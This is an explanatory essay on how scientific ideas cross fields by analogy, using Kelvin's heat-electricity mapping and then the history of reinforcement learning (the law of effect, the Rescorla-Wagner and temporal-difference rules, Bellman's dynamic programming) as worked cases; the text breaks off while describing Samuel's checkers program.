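# How scientific ideas move between fields by analogy, with reinforcement learning as the worked case

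## What does it mean for one field to borrow from another by analogy?

An analogy is a comparison between two things, or two systems of things, that highlights how they are alike. Scientists use analogies both to explain what they know and to guess at what they don't. Analogies have suggested fruitful lines of inquiry in many fields, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), though the eighteenth-century chemist Joseph Priestley may have overstated the case when he called analogy "our best guide in all philosophical investigations". In 1769, Priestley suggested that the electric force weakens with the square of the distance, as gravity does. He reasoned from the fact that a hollow charged sphere has no electrical influence on anything inside it, just as a hollow shell of uniform density has no gravitational influence on anything inside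 it. He borrowed the relation between force and distance from the theory of gravity, but nothing about planets or falling bodies.

### Source, target and mapping

An analogy applies ideas from a familiar field, called the source, to another field, called the target. For Priestley, gravitation was the source and electricity the target. The mapping pairs things and relations in the source with their counterparts in the target. In this case, mass corresponds to charge, and gravitational pull to electric force.

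Any source offers far more facts than anyone would want to carry across, so a theory of analogy has to explain which ones are selected. The psychologist Dedre Gentner began *Structure-Mapping* (1983) by arguing that sharing more features does not make an analogy better. "Three is to six as two is to four" and "three is to six as 200 is to 400" are equally true and equally apt, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200. Similarly, a battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to drive something else, and the analogy is no better if both are also cylindrical.

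Gentner's account depends on how people represent knowledge. An attribute is a statement about one object, such as "the sun is yellow." A relation links two or more objects, as in "the planet revolves around the sun." A higher-order relation links statements, as in "the sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve." Under her rules for interpreting an analogy, people discard attributes and try to keep relations, preferring those that higher-order relations bind into a connected system. She calls this preference the systematicity principle.

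The comparison of the atom with the solar system, which physicists associate with Ernest Rutherford, illustrates these rules. The sun corresponds to the nucleus and a planet to an electron. The relations "more massive than", "attracts" and "revolves around" carry over to the atom, while "yellow" is dropped because it is an attribute. "Hotter than" is also a relation between sun and planet, but nobody infers that the nucleus is hotter than the electron. This is because mass, distance, attraction and revolution depend on one another in a way that does not involve temperature. If the attraction were weaker, the distance would grow, and if the planet were heavier than the sun, the sun would circle the planet. A single set of equations relates these quantities, and an equation of the same form, with electric charges in place of gravitating masses, relates their counterparts in the atom.

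Gentner had some evidence that people read analogies in this way. Her subjects wrote out what they took comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb" to mean, and judges who did not know the theory sorted each statement as an attribute or a relation. Most of the statements were relations, which was not the case when the same subjects described the objects themselves. Subjects also gave the highest aptness ratings to the analogies for which they had written the most relational material. Gentner's review *Analogy* (2025) reports general agreement that mapping works by aligning relations. The psychologist Keith Holyoak put more weight on purpose, arguing that people carry across what bears on the problem they are trying to solve. Neither account gives a way to determine whether a claim reached by analogy is true. Gentner's rules depend only on the form of the knowledge, so they will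 produce a false claim about the target as readily as a true one.

A claim that the mapping suggests but that has not yet been tested is called a candidate inference. In *Analogical Reasoning*, Gentner and Smith (2012) use the example of comparing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere to water in a bathtub. Emissions correspond to the tap and removal to the drain. Someone who knows that the water level falls only when the drain outpaces the tap can infer that carbon dioxide will fall only when removal exceeds emissions, so merely cutting emissions is not enough. Bubble bath suggests no inference about the atmosphere because it is not connected to the system of flows that the two share.

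Philosophers sort the same material by what investigators know at the time. The positive analogy is the set of features that the source and target are known to share, the negative analogy is the set known to differ, and the neutral analogy is the set of source features whose counterparts in the target are still uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces these terms to John Maynard Keynes in 1921. The philosopher Mary Hesse developed them in the 1960s in her work on scientific models. New candidate inferences come from the neutral analogy, which shrinks as tests move its features into the positive or negative analogy.

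### A worked example: heat and electricity

In February 1842, seventeen-year-old William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, published a paper connecting the steady flow of heat through solids with the theory of electric charges at rest.

Put a small ball that gives out heat at a constant rate P in the middle of a very large block of uniform material, and wait until temperatures stop changing. Heat no longer accumulates anywhere, so the whole of P must cross every imaginary sphere around the ball. A sphere of radius r has an area of 4πr², so the flow through each unit of area is P/(4πr²). By Joseph Fourier's law of conduction, this flow equals the conductivity of the material, k, times the rate at which temperature falls with distance. Adding up the fall from radius r outwards gives the temperature at r, measured from that of the distant parts of the block:

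T(r) = P/(4πkr)

Now take a metal sphere carrying a charge Q in a uniform insulating medium. The electric field at distance r is Q/(4πεr²), where ε is a constant of the medium called its permittivity. The field is also the rate at which the electric potential falls with distance, the potential at a point being the work needed to bring a unit of charge there from far away. The same addition gives:

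V(r) = Q/(4πεr)

The temperature around a heated sphere halves when the distance from its center doubles, and so does the electric potential around a charged sphere. The correspondence holds for other shapes too, because temperature and potential obey the same equation wherever there is no heat source and no charge.

| Steady heat flow | Electrostatics |
|---|---|
| Temperature, T | Potential, V |
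| Strength of heat source, P | Charge, Q |
| Conductivity, k | Permittivity, ε |
| Heat flow per unit area | Electric field times ε |
| Surface of equal temperature | Surface of equal potential |

With this mapping, results on one side become results on the other. Thomson, in *Reprint of Papers on Electrostatics and Magnetism*, starts from a closed surface of constant temperature with all the heat sources inside it. The temperature outside depends only on the form and temperature of that surface, so one can replace the real sources with others spread over the surface without changing the temperature outside. In electrostatics, the corresponding result is that charges inside a closed surface of equal potential act on the outside exactly as a suitable layer of charge on the surface would. This is easy to see for heat but much harder for forces between distant particles. Thomson later learned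 that Michel Chasles, Carl Friedrich Gauss and George Green had all published the general theorems before him.

Which field serves as the source depends on what the investigator already knows how to solve. Thomson at first worked in the opposite direction. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Thomson, Sir William (Baron Kelvin of Largs)* (2008), in 1842 he wanted only to use electrical theory to solve problems about heat. In 1845 he obtained a copy of Green's 1828 essay, realized that his own paper had rested on equating temperature with potential, and began to restate electrical theory in terms of heat.

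A hollow metal box shows where the analogy between heat and electricity holds and where it fails. If the outside of a solid block stays at one temperature and the block contains no heat source, every point inside eventually reaches that temperature. Similarly, a closed conductor with no charge in its cavity has the same potential throughout and no field inside. Michael Faraday confirmed this in the 1830s by building a cube twelve feet across, charging it until sparks flew from its outer surface, and sitting inside with candles and electrometers, which showed no effect. Heating the cube as strongly would have harmed him. A change in temperature alters a body's physical state, including its density and conductivity, whereas raising the potential of everything in a region together has no physical effect.

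The negative analogy also includes energy and time. A steady flow of heat needs a constant supply of energy, whereas charges in a perfect insulator could stay in place forever. The changing temperatures of a block that is still warming up also have no counterpart in electrostatics.

Whether electric action passes through a medium was an important neutral feature of the analogy in the 1840s. Physicists agreed that heat passes from each part of a body to the next. Most of them thought that charges act on each other directly across a distance, but Faraday held that the action travels through the medium between them. The shared equations could not settle the question, and Thomson did not claim that they did. He regarded the link as mathematical and used it to argue that Faraday's approach and the older one led to the same measurable results. This way of working strongly influenced James Clerk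 Maxwell, who later built a theory in which electric action does pass through the space between charges.

### Kinds of borrowing

Thomson carried over equations. Other loans between fields carry less, or carry something different, and historians and scientists tend to call them all analogies.

A field borrows least when it takes only vocabulary from another. Molecular biologists speak of a genetic code and of its transcription and translation, but they can't use linguistics to predict what a ribosome will do. Borrowing a concept also gives researchers something to look for. When physiologists took up the engineers' idea of negative feedback, in which a deviation triggers a correction that reduces it, they could look in the body for a part that detects the deviation and a part that corrects it. They did not have to match the body piece by piece with any particular machine.

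A model built by analogy matches the parts of one system to the parts of another, and it can be useful even if one of the matches is wrong. The French engineer Sadi Carnot likened a heat engine to an engine driven by falling water. Heat drops from a hot reservoir to a cold one as water drops from a high level to a low one, and the size of the drop limits the work that a given quantity of heat or water can do. In Carnot's model, all the heat reaches the cold reservoir, just as all the water reaches the lower level. James Joule's experiments were evidence against this, because they showed heat and work turning into each other. Physicists gave up the conservation of heat but kept the idea that the limit on work depends on the two temperatures.

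The philosopher Paul Humphreys uses the term "formal template" for a set of equations or an algorithm that people can use in many fields without relying on facts about the field it came from. Ohm's law and Poiseuille's law, for example, have the same form. The voltage difference along a wire equals the current times a constant, and the pressure difference along a pipe equals the flow times a constant. Fourier's equation for heat also describes a pollutant spreading through still water and, after a change of variables, the price of a stock option. An analyst can use it to price options without knowing anything about heat, but needs to know whether share prices behave as the equation assumes.

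Gentner's theory distinguishes an analogy from a template by whether the hearer has to discard facts about the source. A hearer told that "the atom is like the solar system" has to discard facts about the sun, but "the atom is a central force system" leaves nothing to discard because its source is already abstract. She treats the two as ends of a continuum. Thomson's comparison moved from analogy toward template, beginning as a likeness between heat and electricity and becoming an equation that students now learn without reference to either.

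Researchers can borrow a laboratory or computing method from another field without assuming that its subject resembles their own. Biologists took X-ray diffraction from the physics of crystals, and statisticians took the Monte Carlo method, which estimates a quantity by repeated random sampling, from nuclear weapons research. In both cases, the method only had to work on the borrowers' material.

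### From finding a source to testing the result

Gentner and Smith divide reasoning by analogy into retrieval, mapping and evaluation. For scientific work, it helps to treat adaptation as a separate step between mapping and evaluation.

Someone must first find a source, and in laboratory experiments people often overlook a useful one that they have only just read about. Mapping then matches parts of the source to parts of the target and yields candidate inferences. Adaptation changes whatever does not fit the target. When Thomson tried to bring Faraday's results under his scheme, the case of conductors with only air between them followed almost at once. Other insulating materials did not fit so easily, so he added a further law for them, assuming that their smallest parts become polarized as Siméon Denis Poisson had described for magnets. Finally, the inferences have to be tested in the target.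 In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a synthetic compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed from this similarity that it might share morphine's narcotic effects as well. Trials on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people were needed to establish that meperidine relieves pain.

Analogies vary in how much they support the hypotheses they suggest. Charles Darwin wrote in 1860 that the analogy with the breeding of domestic animals and plants helped to make natural selection probable "in some very slight degree". He based his case on the many facts that the hypothesis explained. At the other extreme, engineers have used water flowing through a model to predict the stresses in a twisted structure. Within the limits of the idealization, they can treat the measurement as a proof because they already know that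 the same equations govern the flow and the stresses. Most analogies between disciplines are closer to Darwin's, and the criteria for judging them are disputed.

### The reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, took mathematics from control theory and a concept from psychology, and its algorithms later gave neuroscientists a model of the brain. In reinforcement learning, a learner uses rewards and penalties to work out which actions to take, without being shown the right ones. The learner, called the agent, might be a program playing backgammon. At each step it is in some state (the position on the board and the roll of the dice) and chooses an action (a legal move). The move leads to a new state and a reward signal, a number that measures how good the latest outcome was, perhaps 1 for winning the game and 0 at every other step. The agent's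 policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of a state is the total future reward the agent can expect from it under a given policy, usually with later rewards counting for less. If R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the next three rewards and γ is a number between 0 and 1, value is the average, over all the ways the game might go, of R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on. With γ at 0.9, a win three steps away contributes 0.81. A position can thus have a high value even if the move leading to it earns no reward, and it is hard for the agent to discover which of its many unrewarded moves helped bring about the win.

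## What did reinforcement learning take from the study of animal learning?

Psychologists were studying how animals discover which actions bring rewards long before anyone wrote a program to play backgammon. In the 1890s, the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in "puzzle boxes" with food in view outside. To get out of one box, a cat had to press down a platform, claw at a string and push a bar. Most of the cats began by biting and clawing at everything within reach, and found the right movements by accident. Over repeated trials they stopped making the useless movements, and in one case the escape time fell from 300 seconds to 6 or 7.

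### The law of effect

Thorndike called the general principle he drew from these experiments the law of effect. If satisfaction closely follows an animal's response to a situation, the connection between the situation and the response grows stronger, and the animal becomes more likely to respond the same way when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the more the connection changes.

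Psychologists have disputed the law ever since, and Thorndike himself revised it, partly because the effects of reward and punishment turned out not to be equal and opposite. Even so, Andrew Barto treats it as the basic principle of the field in *Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Barto and his first doctoral student, Richard Sutton, shared the 2024 Turing Award, a leading prize in computing, for their work on reinforcement learning.

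Thorndike described trial-and-error learning as "selecting and connecting", and it requires both. Natural selection selects successful variants but does not connect each one to a particular situation. A pupil who memorizes an answer key connects answers to questions without trying any alternatives. Thorndike's cats tried different actions and remembered which one had worked in which box. Barto writes that, in computing terms, the law of effect combines search with memory, so the search gets easier with experience and may eventually become unnecessary.

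### Predictors that act as rewards

The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov studied a kind of learning in which the animal's behavior doesn't affect what happens next. His dogs salivated when given food, but at first they did not salivate at the sound of a metronome. After Pavlov had several times started the metronome shortly before bringing the food, they salivated at the sound alone. Psychologists call this classical conditioning. They call the kind of learning Thorndike studied, where the outcome depends on what the animal does, instrumental conditioning. The word "reinforcement" seems to have entered the study of animal learning with the 1927 English translation of Pavlov's book.

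Pavlov also described a dog that had already learned to salivate to a metronome. His assistant then showed it a black square just before starting the metronome, and gave it no food on these trials. Within ten trials the dog was salivating at the sight of the square. In this process, called second-order conditioning, the metronome played the part that food had played in the original training.

Similarly, when animals learn actions, a stimulus that reliably predicts a reward comes to act as a reward itself. Psychologists call this secondary reinforcement. People work for money, for example, because of what they expect to get with it.

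Thorndike's law of effect concerns satisfaction that closely follows an action, but animals can also learn when the reward comes late. The psychologist Clark Hull proposed two mechanisms to explain this. In the first, an action leaves a trace in the nervous system, and a reward can strengthen the action while some of the trace remains. Hull estimated from the data then available that the trace disappears in 30 to 40 seconds. He explained learning over longer delays by secondary reinforcement, which spreads backwards from the goal. The last stretch of a maze becomes rewarding because food follows it, then the stretch before that, until the rat meets some reward at every stage. In experiments, delay impaired learning less when regular stimuli filled the wait, as would be expected from Hull's proposal.

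### The first learning machines

Computer pioneers took up the law of effect almost as soon as there were computers. In a 1948 report, Alan Turing described a "pleasure-pain system". When the machine reaches a configuration it has no instruction for, it picks an action at random and provisionally records the choice in its table. A pain signal erases all provisional entries, and a pleasure signal makes them permanent.

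Turing did little to develop the design, and it has an obvious weakness. Each signal affects every guess since the last signal in the same way, so a bad choice in a successful run becomes permanent along with the good ones. The difficulty is in telling which decisions led to the success. The artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky later gave this difficulty its usual name, the credit-assignment problem, and it is another form of Hull's problem of delayed reward.

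In 1954, Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark used a digital computer to simulate a neural network that learned from reinforcement. A neural network, loosely based on the anatomy of the brain, consists of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The same year, Minsky's doctoral dissertation described an analog machine made of components he called Stochastic Neural-Analog Reinforcement Calculators, each meant to resemble a connection between nerve cells that changes with use. Minsky may also have been the first to see that secondary reinforcement could matter for artificial learners.

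In the early 1960s, Donald Michie described MENACE, a machine that played tic-tac-toe with matchboxes and beads. It had one box for each position on the board, and each box held beads in a different color for each possible move. The operator drew a bead at random from the box for the current position and made the move it stood for. If MENACE won, the operator added beads of the drawn color to each box used in the game, and if it lost, the operator removed some of that color. Good moves gradually became more probable, without anyone having to know the right move.

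### Trial and error without the trials

MENACE was an exception by then. According to Barto, genuine trial-and-error learning had largely disappeared from machine learning research, although many researchers believed they were still studying it. He thinks they had confused it with error correction.

In error correction, which researchers now usually call supervised learning, a teacher supplies the right answer to each example. Suppose a network should output 1 when shown a picture of a cat, and it outputs 0.3. The error is 0.7, and an algorithm can use that number to compute which way to adjust each connection. In trial and error, the learner receives only an evaluation. If a move in a game earns 0.3 points, the learner can't tell from the score whether a different move would have earned more, or which one, so it has to try others.

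The critic who evaluates the learner doesn't need to know the right answer, or even what the learner did. A spectator can see that a throw missed the basket without knowing anything about the nerve signals that moved the thrower's arm. Barto considers this a key strength of reinforcement learning, and probably one reason nervous systems use it.

Barto's best evidence of confusion about trial and error comes from Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff, who in 1960 published an influential rule for adjusting the connections of a simple network. They compared the process to a workplace: "The boss continually seeks a better worker by trial and error experimentation". But their rule computed the difference between the network's output and a known correct output, without trying alternatives. Barto partly blames the phrase "trial and error", in which "error" really means an evaluation or a test.

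The case of Farley and Clark is less clear. Near the end of their 1954 paper, they hoped that such systems would come to classify patterns and generalize, and their next paper, in 1955, dealt only with those abilities. They may have changed interests rather than confused the two kinds of learning. Barto also mentions a more ordinary cause of the decline, which is that most artificial intelligence researchers turned from learning to programs that manipulate symbols, and regarded trial and error as a typical weak method. Barto was himself a participant in this history, since he and Sutton spent much of their early careers arguing that reinforcement learning and supervised learning differ.

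Still, the language of the period supports him. Widrow and Hoff, and Frank Rosenblatt, who designed a well-known early network called the perceptron, used the terms reward and punishment to describe machines that needed to be given correct answers. Engineers had kept the psychologists' vocabulary but dropped the relation between an action and its consequences, which was at the center of Thorndike's law. Widrow returned to that relation in 1973, when he and two colleagues modified the 1960 rule to learn blackjack from wins and losses alone. They called this "learning with a critic", as opposed to learning with a teacher, but Widrow did not pursue it much further.

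### Klopf's pleasure-seeking neurons

*Brain Function and Adaptive Systems* (Klopf, 1972) revived the law of effect by applying it to single nerve cells. Harry Klopf, a physiologist, conjectured that each neuron in the brain is a hedonist that treats signals that excite it as pleasure and signals that inhibit it as pain, and adjusts itself to get more pleasure and less pain.

The adjustment happens at the synapses, the junctions through which a neuron receives signals from other neurons. When a neuron fires, the synapses that helped to make it fire become "eligible" for change for a while. If the neuron then receives more excitation, all its eligible synapses grow stronger, and the same inputs become more likely to make it fire in future. If it receives more inhibition, they weaken. Eligibility serves the same purpose as Hull's fading trace, because it allows a consequence to change a connection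 that was active some time earlier.

Klopf's hypothesis draws an analogy from the whole animal to the neuron. The neuron's firing corresponds to the animal's response, its incoming signals to the situation, and its synapses to Thorndike's connections. "Pleasure" and "pain" stand for two kinds of input, and the mechanism doesn't require the cell to feel anything.

In *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a Communications of the ACM interview with Barto and Sutton, Barto remembers Klopf's proposal as "kind of a crazy idea", because researchers then treated neurons as logic gates. Klopf also disagreed with the biology of his time, which explained much of what living things do by homeostasis, the tendency to keep conditions such as body temperature steady. He thought that intelligence comes from trying to maximize something, so his report's subtitle called his theory "heterostatic".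 For the same reason, he complained that machine learning had turned into pattern recognition and lost sight of learners that want something from their surroundings.

Later findings about synapses contradict some details of Klopf's hypothesis. Whether single neurons follow a law of effect is still an open question, but reinforcement learning did not depend on the answer. Barto and Sutton began by assessing the hypothesis and took from it the distinction between evaluation and correction, the idea of eligibility, and an interest in psychologists' findings on conditioning.

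### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Psychologists discovered that pairing a stimulus with an outcome is not always enough to produce learning. In a typical experiment, a rabbit hears a tone and then receives a puff of air in the eye, until it closes its inner eyelid at the tone alone. The experimenter then presents a light together with the tone before each puff. Even after many such pairings, the rabbit hardly responds to the light by itself. Rabbits trained with the tone and light together from the start do learn about the light. Psychologists call this effect blocking. Leon Kamin, who first reported it in 1968, suggested that animals learn only when something surprises them.

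In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned Kamin's suggestion into a rule. After each trial, the strength of every stimulus that was present changes by

ΔV = α(R − V_total)

V is the associative strength of one stimulus, or how strongly it makes the animal expect the outcome, and ΔV is the change in V. V_total is the sum of V for all the stimuli present on the trial. R is the strength that the outcome can support, which is larger for a bigger outcome and 0 if nothing happens. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the animal learns from one trial. (Rescorla and Wagner used the product of two numbers instead of α, one for the stimulus and one for the outcome.) The expression in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the animal expected.

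Let R be 1 and α be 0.5. The tone's associative strength starts at 0, rises to 0.5 after one trial and 0.75 after two, and eventually gets very close to 1, when the animal expects the puff almost perfectly. If the experimenter then adds a light, V_total is about 1 + 0 and the error is about 1 − 1 = 0, so the light gains almost nothing. If the tone and light are instead presented together from the start, with both at 0, the error on the first trial is 1 and each gains 0.5.

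Sutton and Barto pointed out in 1981 that this is almost exactly the rule that Widrow and Hoff had published in 1960. Two fields had arrived at it separately. In conditioning, the rule does not need a teacher, because a rabbit that expects a puff of air soon finds out whether the puff comes. A learner can therefore use error correction for its predictions even when it has to choose its actions by trial and error because nothing tells it the right one.

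### The temporal-difference rule

Rescorla and Wagner treated a whole trial as a single event. Their rule takes no account of whether the tone came before the light or after it, or of how long the animal waited, although timing has strong effects on conditioning. Sutton, working from Klopf's ideas and the psychological literature, looked for a rule that would operate from moment to moment. In its simplest form, the temporal-difference (TD) rule that he arrived at is

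ΔV(s) = α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the present state, for example "the tone is on", and s′ is the state that follows it. V(s) and V(s′) are the learner's current estimates of the two states' values, and r is the reward received on the way from s to s′. As before, α is the learning rate and γ is the discount on later rewards. The expression in square brackets is the TD error.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives this rule alongside the simpler one, in which the error is r − V. Both rules add a fraction α of the error to the old estimate. The new rule's error also includes γV(s′), the discounted value of the next state, which is zero when γ is 0. The error includes this term because a state's value is, on average, the next reward plus the discounted value of the state after it.

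As Barto notes, the rule is unusual because the learner corrects its predictions partly by using its own later predictions. Later predictions are useful for this because they usually rest on more information. If a forecaster gives an even chance of rain on Saturday when asked on Monday, and a 90 percent chance when asked on Friday, she has reason to think Monday's figure was too low before Saturday comes. The rule also includes the actual reward, r, which keeps the estimates tied to what really happens.

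The new term is also a mathematical version of secondary reinforcement. If the next state has a high value, moving into it changes the estimate just as a reward of that size would. In Communications of the ACM, Barto traces TD learning to animal learning theory, in which "predictors of reward act as reward themselves". Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program had corrected its predictions in a similar way without reference to animals.

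### Second-order conditioning in numbers

The two rules give different predictions for Pavlov's black square experiment. Suppose a light already predicts food and has a value of 1. A tone with a value of 0 now comes on just before the light, and no food follows. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9.

The Rescorla-Wagner model treats this as one trial with both stimuli present. The animal expected 0 + 1 = 1 and got 0, so the error is −1 and each stimulus loses 0.5. The tone ends at −0.5, which amounts to an expectation that there will be no food.

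Under the TD rule there are two moments to consider. When the tone gives way to the light, no food has arrived, but the learner has moved from a state worth 0 to a state worth 1. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and the tone gains 0.45. When the light goes off and nothing follows, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, and the light falls to 0.5. Repeating the trial gives these values:

| After trial | Tone, Rescorla-Wagner | Light, Rescorla-Wagner | Tone, TD | Light, TD |
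|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 3 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| 4 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

Animals at first behave as the TD rule implies. Pavlov's dog came to salivate at the square. In experiments of this kind, the response to the new stimulus grows and then fades, because the old one is losing its connection with food. This fading makes second-order conditioning hard to demonstrate unless the experimenter mixes in some trials with food to maintain the original association. After a great many mixed trials, however, the tone often becomes a signal that no food is coming, as the Rescorla-Wagner rule implies.

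The TD rule also led to an untested prediction about blocking. It concerns a light that already fully predicts a puff of air, and an added tone that starts one step before the light and stays on with it until the puff. (V now stands for the expected puff instead of expected reward, but the arithmetic is the same.) Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the light blocks the tone. Under the TD rule, if the values of stimuli that occur together are added up, the tone gains 0.45 when the light comes on. The two together then predict 1.45, but the puff is worth only 1, so each loses half the excess of 0.45. After one trial the tone stands at about 0.23 and the light at about 0.78. With more trials they approach 0.9 and 0.1, so the tone ends up with most of the predictive value that the light had.

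James Kehoe and two colleagues tried this with rabbits in 1987, and the earlier stimulus did escape blocking while the trained one lost strength. An algorithm based partly on the psychology of conditioning had correctly predicted a surprising result in conditioning. The TD rule is not a complete theory of conditioning, though. Its predictions about timing depend heavily on how the modeler represents a stimulus that lasts for several moments, and it needs a further assumption to turn an expectation into a response such as a blink or salivation.

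The TD error can guide actions as well as predictions. If a move takes a backgammon player from a position worth 0.4 to one worth 0.6, the player can count the move as a success without waiting for the game to end. Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson used the error in both ways in a 1983 program that learned to balance a pole. One part learned to predict by correcting its errors, and the other learned to act by trial and error, using changes in the predictions as its immediate reward.

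### How far the likeness goes

The mapping between the two fields was by then fairly complete:

| Animal learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Situation or stimulus | State |
| Response | Action |
| Food, pain and other primary reinforcers | Reward signal |
| Connections between situations and responses | Policy |
| Strength of a learned predictor of reward | Value |
| Surprise | Prediction error |

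Some facts about animals can be made to fit this scheme. Food is worth more to a hungry rat than to one that has just eaten, which a designer can represent by making hunger part of the state. Thorndike's cats chose among the things cats instinctively do when confined, and in reinforcement learning the designer likewise specifies which actions are available in each state. Other facts have no clear counterpart. A hungry rat runs faster through a maze it already knows, but the standard framework deals with which action an agent chooses, not how vigorously it acts.

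Engineers also use an animal training method that the psychologist B. F. Skinner called shaping. He and his colleagues once tried to teach a pigeon to bowl by swiping a wooden ball with its beak. They waited a long time for a swipe to reward, but none came. They then began to reward anything remotely like one, at first just looking at the ball, and raised the standard as the bird improved. Within minutes it was hitting the ball hard. A program that never happens to earn a reward has nothing to learn from, so researchers often start it on an easier version of the task and gradually increase the difficulty.

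The law of effect did not cover learning without reward, which some psychologists thought was the more important kind. In 1929, Hugh Blodgett reported an experiment in which one group of rats always found food at the end of a maze, while another group at first found none. The unrewarded rats seemed to learn little, but when food appeared they quickly caught up with the others, so they must have been learning the maze all along. Edward Tolman argued from results like this that rats form a "cognitive map" of their surroundings, which they can use once they have a reason to go somewhere.

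Neither Thorndike's law nor the simple TD rule accounts for Blodgett's rats, because without reward nothing strengthens a connection or raises a value. Reinforcement learning researchers later wrote programs that learn a model of their environment, much like Tolman's map, and Sutton told Communications of the ACM that he would count these as part of the same subject as trial and error. An agent with such a model can compare routes before it takes a step. Control engineers had been making such calculations since the 1950s, mostly with models they had written down in advance and without any learning.

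## How was reinforcement learning joined to control theory?

Control theory studies how to make a system, such as an aircraft or a chemical plant, behave as its designer intends. The part that matters most for reinforcement learning comes from the mathematician Richard Bellman. In the summer of 1949, while he was a consultant at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that worked for the US Air Force, a colleague suggested that he study problems in which each decision affects later ones.

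Bellman called his method dynamic programming. Dreyfus's *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming* reprints Bellman's explanation of the name. The secretary of defense, Charles Wilson, hated the word "research", so Bellman wanted to disguise his mathematics as "something not even a Congressman could object to". The story can't be entirely right, because Wilson took office in 1953 and Bellman had used the name in the title of a 1952 paper.

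### Bellman's method

Someone who has to make twenty decisions in a row, with two options each time, has about a million sequences to compare. If chance affects the results, even the best fixed sequence may do badly, because the right next step depends on how the earlier ones turned out. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, argued that a decision-maker needs only a policy, a rule for choosing the next decision based on the system's current state.

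To find the best policy, Bellman used what he called the principle of optimality. Whatever the first decision is, the later decisions must be the best ones for the state it leads to. One can therefore judge a first decision by adding its immediate reward to the largest total reward possible afterwards.

One of Bellman's examples has two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, and a single delicate machine. Suppose each mine holds 100 bars of gold. In Anaconda, the machine has an 80 percent chance of bringing out 30 percent of the gold, and otherwise it brings out nothing and breaks beyond repair. In Bonanza, it has a 90 percent chance of bringing out 20 percent. The first attempt yields an average of 24 bars in Anaconda and 18 in Bonanza. But if the owner tries each mine once, starting with Bonanza yields more in total, because the machine is more likely to survive for the second attempt. The average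 is 18 + 0.9 × 24 = 39.6 bars, compared with 24 + 0.8 × 18 = 38.4 when starting with Anaconda. For any number of attempts, Bellman's solution is to divide each mine's average yield by the chance of losing the machine there, and to choose the mine with the larger result. Here that is Bonanza, with 180 to Anaconda's 120. The owner repeats the calculation after each success, because the mine just used then holds less gold.

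### The equation for a Markov decision process

In *A Markovian Decision Process*, Bellman (1957) gave problems like this a general form. A Markov decision process has a set of states and a set of actions. Each pair of state and action has an average immediate reward and a probability of moving to each possible next state. Both depend only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there.

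A model in which the future depends only on the current state and action can still account for the past, because the modeler can include the relevant history in the state. Bellman's example was a factory machine that wears out. At each stage, the operator can keep producing, inspect the machine or replace a part. The chance of a breakdown depends on the machine's history, so Bellman's state records how many items the machine has made since the operator last examined each possible source of trouble.

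When a process has no fixed end and later rewards count for less, Bellman's equation is usually written as

V\*(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′)]

V\*(s) is the value of state s under the best policy, and maxₐ means the largest result that any action a can give. R(s, a) is the average immediate reward for taking action a in state s. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state will be s′, and Σ adds up the results for all possible next states, so the last term is the average value of the next state, discounted by γ. (Bellman's 1957 version counted the stages that remained instead of discounting.)

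Suppose a corridor has two squares, A and B, and a goal beyond B. An agent can step right or left. Stepping from B to the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, and every other step earns 0. The discount factor, γ, is 0.9. Going left only delays the reward, so the best action on both squares is to go right. The value of B is 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, and the value of A is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Anyone who knows the layout can work this out without taking a step.

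In larger problems, the system may return to states it has already visited, so there is no single end to work back from. One can instead start with any guesses for the values, use the right-hand side of the equation to recalculate every state's value, and repeat. Each sweep through the states multiplies the largest error by at most γ. When γ is 0.9, the error falls to less than a hundredth of its original size within 44 sweeps. Researchers use the term "backing up" for recalculating a state's value from the values of the states that follow it.

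The method requires the user to know all the rewards and probabilities, and the computer must go through every state, usually many times. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the system, a problem Bellman called the "curse of dimensionality". A system described by ten quantities, each with ten possible values, has ten billion states.

Bellman developed dynamic programming for decisions under uncertainty, and took several years to apply it to classical control problems, such as returning a disturbed system to equilibrium as quickly as possible. He had been using the calculus of variations on these problems, and found that a small change in the problem could completely change the solution. Eventually he realized that a controller also needs a policy. Engineers already used the term "feedback control" for responding to the present state of a system.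 He wrote of seeing the connection earlier, "I should have, but I didn't." *Dynamic Programming and Feedback Control* (Bellman and Kalaba, 1959) treated feedback control in general as a series of decisions.

### Samuel's checkers program

In the same years Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, worked in his spare time on a program that learned to play checkers. Samuel estimated that exploring every line of play would take a very fast computer 10²¹ centuries. His program instead looked a few moves ahead, usually at least three, and scored each position it reached by a weighted sum of features of the board. The most important feature was the piece advantage, and the program chose 16 others from a list of 38.

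The program then worked back from the scored positions to the present one. It assumed that it would choose the move with the highest score on each of its own turns and that its opponent would choose the move with the lowest. Samuel called the result the backed-up score of the present position.

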